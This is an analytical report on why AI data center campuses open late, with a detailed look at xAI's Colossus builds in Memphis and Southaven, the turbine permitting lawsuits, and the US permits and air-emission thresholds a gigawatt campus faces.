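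Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations when it made the forecast, about 1% of the projects in its database. That probably understates how many projects have been abandoned, because a developer with no land and no tenant has little reason to announce it. Experienced developers often withdraw an application before a public vote and try again in another county, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so a project can lose its site without being cancelled.

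Projects that are well under way also run late. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to take four months to deliver the first 50 MW of a campus for the cloud company Nebius. Late equipment and slow installation of the cooling and electrical systems extended this to 10 or 11 months, which SemiAnalysis still considered very fast. Core Scientific had told investors it would deliver 250 MW to another cloud company, CoreWeave, by the end of 2025. In late October, several buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, had no chillers.

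SemiAnalysis attributes many of these delays to inexperience, and Olivia Wang, who co-wrote Sightline's report, told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer companies. But QTS, an established developer that publishes the status of its projects, is also behind schedule. Of the nearly 5 GW it had announced since January 2024, about a quarter was still under construction in early 2026 despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

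The longest delay that SemiAnalysis describes is at the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it expected delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expected no power there until 2029, because the campus depends on a gas pipeline that had not received federal approval. Epoch AI, which also uses satellite images, estimates that the full campus will be running at the end of 2028.

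### A pipeline of 20 projects

Half of the capacity planned for a given year can fail to open that year even when the serious projects are only a few months late. In a hypothetical example, developers have announced 20 data centers for the same calendar year.

| Projects | Status on January 1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Under construction | Open in the planned month |
| 6 | Under construction | Open 3 months late, within the year |
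| 2 | Under construction | Open 6 months late, in the next year |
| 5 | Alternative sites for data centers in the rows above | Developers drop them |
| 3 | No land or power agreement | Remain announcements |

An analyst who follows the announcements finds that 10 of the 20 opened during the year, and reports that half were delayed or canceled. Someone who tracks construction by satellite sees only the first 12. Of those, 10 opened during the year (83%), and the average delay was 2.5 months:

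(4 × 0 + 6 × 3 + 2 × 6) / 12 = 2.5

Of the 10 missing data centers, only two were held up by ordinary construction delays. Five were alternative sites for data centers that the developers built elsewhere, so dropping them did not reduce capacity. The other three were never likely to open that year.

Counting megawatts instead of projects can make the result look even worse. If the three projects without land are 1,000 MW each and all the others are 100 MW, the pipeline totals 4,700 MW, of which 1,000 MW opens during the year. The on-time share is then 21% of capacity, compared with 50% of projects, for the same construction progress.

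The year-end cutoff also hides delays. Six of the projects in the example opened three months late and still counted as on time, because they opened before December 31. Epoch AI's five gigawatt forecasts show the same effect. All five missed the month, but the three campuses that got there by November would count as on time for 2026. (These were Epoch AI's dates, not the developers', and five campuses are far too few to confirm Goldman's 60%.)

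A utility with 20 applications should use the 50% figure, because it has to estimate how many of them are real. Anyone estimating when a half-built campus will open should start from the 12 projects under construction. A national forecast would overstate that campus's risk of failure because it includes projects from companies that haven't bought land.

The example also shows how SemiAnalysis could leave its forecast almost unchanged while others reported widespread delays. In the six months to June 2026, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of the year changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out. An analyst who had expected only 10 of the 20 projects to open would have had nothing to revise. But a steady forecast doesn't show that campuses are being built on time, because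 late and early ones can cancel out in the total. The forecast could also be wrong, and the error might not be discovered until someone counts the openings.

### Evidence from later in 2026

Developers opened 2.2 GW in the United States in the first quarter, close to the quarterly average for 2025. To reach Goldman's forecast, they would have to open about 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter, roughly 75% more. At the first quarter's pace, they would open 8.8 GW over the full year, only slightly more than in 2025.

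Some reports that look like updates repeat old counts. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that the firm Currence had found 777 projects, with 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. These are the same figures Sightline gave in February. The amount under construction, at least, would have changed in five months, so Currence was almost certainly using Sightline's data.

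Market reports show plenty of construction, but don't compare it with what developers had promised. Vincent's *CBRE* (2026), an article on the property firm CBRE's figures for the first half of the year, describes record construction and a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main markets. Tenants were evidently taking almost everything that opened, but that doesn't show whether it opened on time. At the end of September, Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) also reported robust construction.

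Rising costs are an indirect sign of pressure on schedules. US construction costs rose 13% in a year, more than twice the global rate and about three times the average of the past decade, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). The figures come from the 2026 cost index by the project management company Turner & Townsend, which analyzed more than 500 projects in 62 markets and surveyed 400 industry experts. The company named increasingly aggressive construction schedules as one cause. The US increase was within the 5–15% range that 60% of respondents to the previous edition, *Data centre cost trends*, had expected for 2026.

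In the survey for that earlier edition, 48% of respondents named the availability of power as the main obstacle to finishing on schedule, according to Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain*. Goldman instead lists shortages of labor and supplies as the most common causes of delay. Both can be right if a lack of power keeps some projects from starting, and shortages of workers and equipment slow the ones that do start.

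## xAI's 122-day build in Memphis

The most famous fast data center build is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. On September 2, Musk posted that 100,000 Nvidia chips had come online there and that the job took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic now uses all of the site's computing capacity. Colossus 1 has 340 MW of IT power, much less than a gigawatt campus, but xAI used the same methods at its gigawatt campus, Colossus 2.

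### From an empty factory to 200,000 chips

The appliance maker Electrolux opened the Memphis factory in 2012 and closed it in 2020, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article by the data center contractor Introl. The timeline below comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Date | Days since work began | Event | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 24, 2024 | 0 | Crews add a road at the factory | 0 |
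| Aug 11, 2024 | 109 | 25,000 chips running | 35 |
| Sep 2, 2024 | 131 | 100,000 chips running | 139 |
| Feb 17, 2025 | 299 | 200,000 chips running | 278 |
| Jul 22, 2025 | 454 | 230,000 chips running | 340 |
| Feb 11, 2026 | 658 | Third substation connected, temporary chillers gone | 340 |

Counting back 122 days from Musk's post gives a start date of May 3, nine days after the roadwork, so his figure is close to the independent one, at least for the start. The end date relies on Musk's own claim. Epoch AI's 139 MW implies the same power per chip as its later figure for 200,000 chips, so Epoch AI probably calculated it from the announced number of chips.

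According to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, Nvidia says training began only 19 days after the first rack arrived. Some headlines applied that figure to all 100,000 chips, which can't be right if 25,000 were already running on August 11, 22 days before Musk's announcement. Measured AI's newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the site came online in July. If training started on a small part of the cluster that month, the first racks arrived between mid-June and mid-July, and crews spent the rest of the summer adding more.

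xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Counted from September 2, that would have been early December, but Epoch AI puts the doubling in mid-February, 168 days after the first announcement. The company may have started its count later, when installation of the new chips began. Even in February, it reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, not on all 200,000.

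### What the 122 days leave out

The 122 days cover converting the building, installing the equipment and starting the computers. They don't include finding a site and making the deal for the factory, which xAI must have done before crews began work on the road. They also leave out building the factory and most of the permanent power and cooling.

On the first day, the power supply was largely improvised. The factory came with a 15 MW connection, according to R&D World, about a ninth of what 100,000 chips needed before cooling. The local utilities approved 150 MW, but Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes it arriving in stages, partly from the existing substation and partly from a new one. xAI had also agreed to let the utility cut its supply when the grid was under stress. The split between grid and generator power in September 2024 is unclear, but with cooling the cluster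 would have needed roughly 170 to 195 MW at full load, more than the 150 MW the utilities had approved.

Musk had received quotes of 18 to 24 months, four and a half to six times as long as the 122 days xAI took, but R&D World describes these as quotes for new construction, which would have included the shell. A slide from the investment firm BOND similarly compares Colossus's 122 days with the 234 days it takes to build an average American house, which also starts from bare ground.

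It might be fairer to compare the quotes with the time xAI took to finish installing the site's permanent equipment. It had connected the third substation and removed the last temporary chillers by February 2026, almost 22 months after work began. That is within the range Musk had rejected, although the site had by then grown to well over twice its original power. The 122-day method let xAI use the computers during most of that time, but xAI had to do some of the work twice. Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell from 340 to 268 MW for several weeks in fall 2025 while xAI replaced chillers with cooling towers.

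### How xAI saved the time

Using an existing building, the most obvious shortcut, might have saved very little time on its own. In the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building, clearing, foundations and the shell take nine months. A developer who starts with a finished building skips that work, but the first workload moves only from month 30 to month 27 because commissioning then has to wait for the substation. If the developer also replaces the substation with rented generators, the first workload moves to month 21. If the developer doesn't wait for permits either, it moves to month 15. xAI took all three shortcuts in Memphis, where the air permit for its turbines came ten months after the cluster opened.

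Mobile generators from the rental company VoltaGrid arrived in June 2024, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, after utilities had indicated that a full grid supply would take years. Gas turbines on trailers followed. Generators alone are poorly suited to AI training because thousands of chips start and pause together, causing sudden changes in the site's power demand. xAI used Tesla's Megapack batteries to absorb these swings and had installed 168 by May 2025.

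R&D World reported that xAI rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Renting avoided the wait for permanent equipment, but at most four projects of that size could do it at once.

The illustrative schedule allows 11 months for fit-out, commissioning and racks, which xAI completed in about four. This was partly because the work overlapped, with a quarter of the chips running while crews installed the rest. Standard racks with built-in liquid cooling also helped, since technicians could repeat the same installation many times. Working around the clock makes a large difference too. With three or four crews instead of one, a site can fit 2,928 working hours into 122 days, while a single crew on a 50-hour week would need more than 13 months.

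xAI also had fewer people to consult. In Memphis, it was the developer, the owner of the chips and their only user, roles that separate companies fill at Abilene. Musk also ran the company that made the batteries. xAI's own account is that it "questioned everything" and removed whatever it considered unnecessary. Nobody can say how many days this saved, but a tenant and a landlord would have had to negotiate many of the same changes.

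### Colossus 2

In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in another part of Memphis, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. This time the company planned from the start to generate its own power. In July it acquired a former Duke Energy power plant six miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, and filled the site with rented turbines. As of May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid power.

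Bisnow, relying on SemiAnalysis, reported in September 2025 that 200 MW was running six months after the purchase. Epoch AI saw 121 chillers in a satellite image from September 8, enough to cool about 200 MW, but several turbines weren't fully connected. Epoch dates the first cluster to October 19. In the same article, Bisnow said a gigawatt was possible within another three months, which was about half a year too early.

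SpaceX's stock-market filing lists 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2 and 122 days for Colossus 1. If the Colossus 2 cluster started on October 19, a 91-day count would begin on July 20, almost five months after land clearing. Measured from the first visible work at each site to its first large cluster, Colossus 1 took 131 days and Colossus 2 took 233.

The larger site took longer to open but opened with more power. Colossus 1 had 139 MW of IT power after 4.3 months, or 32 MW a month. Colossus 2 had 239 MW after 7.7 months, or 31 MW a month. By Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in June 2026, an average of about 61 MW a month since clearing began, so the pace did not slow and probably increased. According to the filing, the clusters in this total contain about 440,000 chips.

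In the summary of the same filing, its *S-1/A*, SpaceX says it was the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The summary's figures run to March 2026, and in early April Colossus 2 had about 490 MW of IT power, or 590 to 690 MW with cooling. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.2 GW, so the claim seems to hold only if both sites are counted.

SpaceX is now trying to build even faster. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) put the construction time for a new Colossus 2 building, nicknamed MiniHard, at about five months, and expected another, on a plot called Gun Range, to take about four. Around the start of November, Musk wrote that Gun Range would be operational by the end of the month and another site, Spam, in December (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). These dates may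 be too early, since Musk claimed in January that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt before it had.

A shortage of power could hold back the new buildings. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted more than 9 GW of data center capacity on the way at Musk's companies, but just over 8 GW of power to supply it. They also noted that SpaceX often finds power for a building after construction has started.

### Turbines in Memphis

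By the spring of 2025, xAI had 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, published aerial photographs of them that May and accused the company of running a power plant without a permit. In July, Shelby County, which includes Memphis, issued an air permit for 15 turbines.

Local officials had argued that the turbines were "nonroad engines", a legal category for portable machines that are exempt from the usual permits. The NAACP and a local group appealed the county's permit, but in December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot. According to the NAACP, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a new rule a month later that it had always treated combustion turbines as stationary sources, even portable ones. That undercut the officials' argument, but by then xAI was removing temporary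 turbines as the substations came online. Cleanview counted 12 in satellite images from May 2026, fewer than the permit allows.

### Turbines in Southaven

In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it needed no permit for its turbines in the state, which were not yet running. The department considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, as Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The number of turbines then grew quickly.

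| Date | Temporary turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Court filings |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP's complaint |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | State regulator |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 69 | Removal agreement |

(Cleanview counted 59 in mid-May, so the official figures may have lagged behind the number on site, and some of the turbines may not have been running.)

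None of these turbines had an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity. Those are different machines for a permanent plant, and xAI had installed none of them by mid-May, so comparing the 69 turbines with the 41 in the permit understates the disagreement. SELC appealed the permit in April, and the state's permit board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

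Neighbors complain about noise as well as pollution. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice, one of the legal groups involved (*Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*). No one spoke in support of the permanent plant at its public hearing in February 2026. Residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise, which they say has lowered the value of their homes (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is trying to buy hundreds of nearby houses, partly to settle the noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

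### The Clean Air Act case

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in federal court, with SELC and Earthjustice as their lawyers. The plaintiffs say the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, and that federal law required a permit before xAI installed them. They want the court to stop the turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI added 19 more turbines between late March and early May.

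In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the plant down while the case continues. Its lawyers argued that the turbines are not mobile, since each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026). xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, and says it relied on the state's letter. Mississippi has also defended the turbines, arguing that the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

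The US Justice Department sided with xAI and claimed the power to end the suit. xAI supported the department in a related appeal, telling the court that the US military relies on its AI model Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but ruled that it couldn't end the case. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the department has since filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can end the case.

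On October 30, Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. The judge accepted that the state had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that the state's view didn't bind the court and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the rules Mississippi had adopted. The ruling removes xAI's main defense, but it doesn't order the turbines shut off or decide whether the company broke the law.

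xAI has not settled with the NAACP. The closest thing to a settlement is xAI's July agreement with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). At the end of August, the company said it had shut down the first 11. Any turbine that arrived in the summer of 2025 and stays until the deadline will have been there for almost two years, about twice the time assumed in the exemption.

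### How far others could repeat it

Colossus 1 is good evidence that a company can fill an existing building with 100,000 chips and start using them in little more than four months. xAI then opened a larger site at about the same rate, which makes it less likely that the first was luck. Together, the two cases are evidence against the claim that the physical work inside the building has to take a year or more.

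Colossus's 122-day build is a poor guide to how long a typical project takes. It was the fastest site in Epoch AI's database, and people study it for its speed. Some of what xAI used is also scarce, including the mobile coolers and rental turbines. xAI's orders made up 67% of the order book at Solaris, its main turbine rental company, according to Cleanview. Few empty industrial buildings are this large, and a campus that starts on a bare field needs months to build the shell, regardless of how its owner makes decisions.

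The spending is also hard to match. SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion.

The legal risk is harder to estimate. Before the October rulings, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that a win for the NAACP would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits. A developer who copies xAI now would know that a federal court has rejected the "mobile" argument, at least under Mississippi's rules.

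The schedule at Colossus 2 shows roughly how much time that argument saved. The permanent plant is due to be finished in early 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News. If xAI had waited for it, the first cluster would have started about two years after land clearing instead of eight months, which is within the range of other large campuses. Two years is probably too long, because without the temporary turbines xAI would have had more reason to hurry the permanent ones or ask for grid power earlier. Even so, much of Colossus 2's speed came from running turbines without an air permit.

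## The permits a campus needs and how long each takes

A developer who wants to avoid xAI's legal risk has to get each approval before starting the work it covers. In the United States, a gigawatt campus needs about ten approvals from city, county, state and federal agencies and from utilities. The table lists them in roughly the usual order. The deadlines come from statutes and agency rules, and some apply in only one state. The last column gives rough planning ranges, not measurements, because no agency collects these times nationally.

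| Approval | Who decides | Trigger | Legal deadline | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Zoning doesn't allow data centers on the land | 12 months in Virginia | 3 to 12 months |
| Site plan and plat (map of lots) | Planning staff or commission | New buildings or lots | 30 days for a plat in Texas | 1 to 6 months |
| Wetlands permit | US Army Corps of Engineers | Filling protected wetlands or streams | 45 days for most nationwide permits | 2 months to over a year |
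| Stormwater permit | State agency or EPA | Disturbing an acre or more | 14 days under EPA's general permit | Days to weeks |
| Minor air permit | State or local air agency | Generators or turbines below federal thresholds | Varies by state | Days to 6 months |
| Major air permit | State or local air agency, or EPA | Emissions at or above those thresholds | 1 year from a complete application | 9 to 18 months |
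| Water and sewer agreement | Local utility | Connection to its pipes | Usually none | Months, or years if the utility has to expand |
| State utility approval | Utility commission | New power plants or transmission lines | 180 days for a line in Texas | 6 to 12 months |
| Building and electrical permits | City or county building department | Each building | 45 days in Texas cities | 1 to 3 months |
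| Certificate of occupancy | Building official | Use of a finished building | Usually none | Days to weeks after inspection |

### Zoning and site plans

Rezoning is the least predictable of these because elected officials make the decision and can refuse. A planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then the council or county board votes. Virginia's 12-month limit doesn't help much in a hard case, because the applicant can agree to extend it and would usually rather wait than lose.

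Developers avoid a local government vote where the existing zoning allows data centers by right, because staff only check the plans against written standards. Texas counties have no general power to zone, so a campus outside city limits there needs no rezoning. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, ended by-right approval for them in March 2025. Opponents of by-right approval usually argue that it takes away neighbors' best chance to bargain over noise, height and traffic.

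The site plan covers roads, drainage, fire access and the position of each building. On a campus, site planning continues long after construction starts. A permit file from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ, 2025) includes a site plan, dated August 30, 2024, for Abilene's second building. Crews had started clearing land three months earlier.

### Wetlands, stormwater and water supply

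A developer needs a permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands or streams that the Clean Water Act protects. Since the Supreme Court's *Sackett* decision in 2023, the act has covered only those wetlands with a continuous surface connection to other protected waters, so many sites need no permit. A project that would destroy no more than half an acre of protected waters can usually use a nationwide permit, a standing approval for a class of work. The Corps has 45 days to respond after the developer submits a complete notice.

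Larger losses require an individual permit, with public notice and a study of alternatives. The Supreme Court's 2006 *Rapanos* opinion cited averages of 788 days for an individual permit and 313 days for a nationwide permit, including applicants' preparation time. Those figures are old, but they explain why developers move a road or a building to stay under half an acre.

Stormwater permits are much simpler. The contractor writes a plan to keep mud out of streams, files a notice and can usually start within two weeks.

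A campus needs a contract with the local utility for water and sewer service. If the pipes and treatment plant have spare capacity, getting service takes months. If they don't, the campus may have to wait for the utility to build more. Residents often object that the campus will compete with them for water in a drought. This objection is stronger against evaporative cooling than against the closed cooling loops used at sites like Abilene.

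### Utility, building and occupancy approvals

A campus may depend on a state approval that the utility, rather than the developer, applies for. Meta's Hyperion campus needed new power plants, so the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's Public Service Commission for permission to build three. Entergy filed in fall 2024, and the commission approved the plants about ten months later, in August 2025. Consumer advocates objected that other customers could end up paying for the plants if Meta left after its initial contract.

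Building permits are faster because inspectors apply a published code. For example, Crusoe registered the third building at the Abilene campus, a $292 million project, with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation on February 13, 2025, and planned to start construction on March 21. Texas cities can't accept a building permit application until the owner has registered the project, so Abilene probably issued the first permit within about five weeks.

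The last approval is the certificate of occupancy, which the building official issues after final inspections. Officials can issue a temporary certificate for part of a building, so a company may be able to use one data hall while crews finish the next.

### Why most campuses avoid federal environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, including issuing some permits, leasing federal land and lending money. The full study, an environmental impact statement, took a median of three and a half years between 2010 and 2018. In 2023, Congress set a limit of two years for these statements and one year for the shorter version, an environmental assessment.

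A private company building on private land with its own money usually needs no federal decision that triggers NEPA. The city issues the zoning and building permits, and the state issues most of the others. Air permits don't trigger NEPA even when EPA issues them, because Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act. The Corps completes the NEPA review for a nationwide wetlands permit when it issues the permit for the whole country, so developers who use it don't need another. An individual wetlands permit does trigger a review, which is another reason to keep wetland losses under half an acre.

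Before the federal changes of 2025, Bye wrote that NEPA review is required whenever the federal government approves an infrastructure project, and that it can take years or even decades. That is a fair warning about interstate pipelines and transmission lines that cross federal land, but it applies much less to the campus itself. NEPA can still delay a private campus that depends on a new pipeline, as the Stargate site in New Mexico does.

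Fewer than 20 states have an environmental review law similar to the federal one, and several of those laws cover only the state's own projects. California's is among the broadest. It applies to any discretionary decision by a state or local agency, including a rezoning, and allows a year for a full environmental impact report. Minnesota allows 280 days for its equivalent, unless the agency extends it. Opponents can then challenge the study in court. Texas, Tennessee, Mississippi and Ohio have no general law of this kind.

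Supporters of state review point out that it is often the only study of a campus's combined effects on water, air, noise and traffic. Without it, separate agencies review each effect, and none has to consider them together. The three campuses that have reached a gigawatt are in Indiana, Texas and Tennessee. This suggests that developers prefer states with less review, although cheap land and available power would also attract them there.

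### Major and minor air permits

Even a campus that takes all its power from the grid needs an air permit for its backup diesel generators. The developer must get a construction permit, under a program called New Source Review, before installing the generators. Large sources of air pollution also need an operating permit, which collects all the air rules for a site in one document.

Whether a construction permit is major or minor depends on how much of each pollutant the site could emit in a year. Regulators assume all equipment runs at full power for the 8,760 hours of the year, unless the permit sets an enforceable limit. Crusoe's application for Abilene, for example, limited each backup generator to 100 or 300 hours a year.

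| Permit and location | Threshold for one pollutant (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| Construction permit, area with clean air, most sources | 250 |
| Construction permit, area with clean air, large steam power plants and 27 other listed types | 100 |
| Construction permit, area that violates the ozone standard | 10 to 100, by severity |
| Operating permit, most areas | 100 |

(These are the thresholds for common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Carbon dioxide alone can't make a source major.)

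A major construction permit requires the best available pollution controls, computer modeling of the effect on nearby air, and a public comment period. The Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide, starting when the application is complete. That year excludes the months of modeling beforehand and any time the agency spends asking for missing information. If the agency misses the deadline, the permit isn't approved automatically, and the developer's main remedy is to sue.

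States write most of the rules for minor permits, and some issue them very quickly. Texas has "standard permits" for common types of equipment, including power generation. In at least two cases, the state authorized a gas power plant within 48 hours of the application, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *A Pollution Footprint the Size of Texas* (2025). In a larger case, Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio, and received its permit 22 days later, on January 14, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). The permit allows 10 tons of formaldehyde a year. That is the federal threshold for a major source of a single hazardous pollutant, so the plant was presumably designed to stay just below it.

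The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter enforcement, objects that standard permits have weaker pollution limits and require no public notice. It also doubts that anyone can review a power plant properly in two days.

### How pollution controls decide the permit

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW gas plant with simple-cycle turbines, which don't use their exhaust heat to make steam. The plant is in an area with clean air, so the threshold is 250 tons a year. It burns about 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas for each megawatt-hour, or 3,000 MMBtu an hour at full power. With low-emission burners but no other controls, a typical turbine emits about 0.092 pounds of nitrogen oxides per MMBtu:

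3,000 × 0.092 × 8,760 / 2,000 = 1,209 tons a year

That is almost five times the threshold. The developer can add selective catalytic reduction, which sprays ammonia into the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. If this removes 90% of the nitrogen oxides, the plant emits 121 tons and qualifies for a minor permit.

| Version of the plant | Nitrogen oxides (tons a year) | Threshold | Permit |
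|---|---|---|---|
| No catalyst, runs all year | 1,209 | 250 | Major |
| Catalyst, runs all year | 121 | 250 | Minor |
| No catalyst, limited to 1,800 hours | 248 | 250 | Minor |
| Catalyst, in an area with severe ozone pollution | 121 | 25 | Major |

Figures from Abilene are close to this estimate. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives 78 tons a year for five turbines with catalysts and a combined capacity of 170.5 MW. At the same rate, a 300 MW plant would emit 137 tons. The Abilene figure includes up to 200 hours a year of diesel use per turbine, which probably explains some of the difference.

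The developer has to stay under the threshold for every pollutant. The same five turbines could emit 116 tons of volatile organic compounds, another ingredient of smog. At that rate, a plant would reach 250 tons of these compounds at about 368 MW, compared with about 547 MW for nitrogen oxides. The ten turbines at Abilene total 360.5 MW, though half of them are a different model with its own emission rates.

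The threshold therefore gives developers a reason to install emission controls, but also to design the plant to stay just below it. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* identified 38 Texas data centers with minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. For more than half, estimated nitrogen oxide emissions were just below the level that would have required public input and a fuller review. One Vantage site outside San Antonio received permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, against a threshold of 100. Staying below a threshold is legal, but when estimates are this close, a small error could put actual emissions above it.

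### Abilene's air permits

The Abilene file shows how a developer can start with minor permits and apply for a major one later. The table combines that file with construction dates from Epoch AI and Cleanview.

| Date | Air permits | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | Crews start clearing land for the first two buildings |
| 2024 | Texas authorizes turbines and generators under minor permits | |
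| September 2024 | Engineers release power plant drawings for permitting | |
| December 2024 | | Crews start clearing land for the turbines |
| January 2025 | Crusoe applies for an operating permit | |
| September 2025 | | First building opens, with five turbines in place |
| 2025 | Crusoe applies for a major permit for 41 more turbines | |
| January 2026 | | Crusoe finishes the ten-turbine plant |

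All ten turbines have catalysts and came under a Texas standard permit. The diesel generators came under a "permit by rule", an even simpler approval for equipment that meets preset conditions. Because the site could emit more than 100 tons a year of several pollutants, it counted as a major source for its operating permit, even though it had only minor construction permits.

The operating permit didn't hold up construction. Crews were already preparing the turbine site when Crusoe applied for the permit, and a company that has filed a complete application on time can generally operate while the agency decides. The January 2025 application listed 18 generators, and the draft in TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit* lists 62, all under the same permit-by-rule registration.

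The 41 extra turbines are too many for a minor permit. TCEQ lists proposed emissions of 760 tons of nitrogen oxides and 870 tons of carbon monoxide a year, even with catalysts. Floodlight reported that the application was pending in 2026.

Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that the two stages should have been a single application. EPA's aggregation policy requires regulators to judge a project as a whole, and in its handbooks EPA calls a minor permit that merely precedes a major one a "sham". Two former TCEQ employees agreed the site should have required a major permit from the start. One of them, Kathryn Guerra, now at the watchdog group Public Citizen, said the plant already exists by the time residents can comment. TCEQ responded that it issues only permits that comply with the rules.

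The case depends on what Crusoe planned in 2024. According to Cleanview, Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova that December, twice as many GE units as the first permit covered, and 19 more in June 2025. These orders support the critics, though Crusoe may have intended some of the turbines for other sites. Against the critics, the plant layout in the permit file shows power lines to only the first two buildings, and Crusoe says the turbines are for backup.

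The objection about weaker controls is less convincing here, because a major permit would probably have required catalysts too. Residents mainly lost notice, modeling and a chance to comment. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the gas plant, learned of the project only after construction began.

The minor permits probably brought the gas plant forward by about nine months. If Crusoe had applied for a major permit in September 2024, received it a year later and still taken 13 months to build, the plant would have been ready in October 2026 instead of January. The first two buildings would have opened on the same dates, because the existing 200 MW substation could supply both. Later buildings might have been delayed, depending on when the campus's larger substation received power.

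### Federal changes since 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centers with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 MW of new load. A gigawatt campus easily qualifies. The order directed agencies to find exemptions from full NEPA review, and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. Opponents argue that such exemptions remove the only federal study of a campus together with its power plant and pipelines. But an executive order can't override a county's zoning or rewrite the Clean Air Act, so it has little direct effect on a campus on private land.

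The order also opened the way for data centers to join FAST-41, a federal program that puts a project's permit schedule on a public website and makes agencies explain missed dates. This helps a project that needs several federal permits, but it can't speed up a state air permit or a local council vote. Critics of fast-track lists worry that agencies will put meeting the published date ahead of careful review.

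The Corps of Engineers named data centers in the edition of its nationwide permit for commercial development that took effect in March 2026. It kept the half-acre limit, so the change mostly removes doubt about who can use the permit. Environmental groups have long objected to nationwide permits because many small losses can add up to a large one.

EPA's changes to air permitting could matter more. A company that needs a major air permit can't start "actual construction" until it has one. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026), this covers permanent work on an emissions unit, such as laying foundations and underground pipes. EPA guidance issued in September 2025 lets a developer build the data center's foundations, steel and outer walls while the air permit is under review. The turbines and generators, their foundations and related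 piping still have to wait for the permit (Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*).

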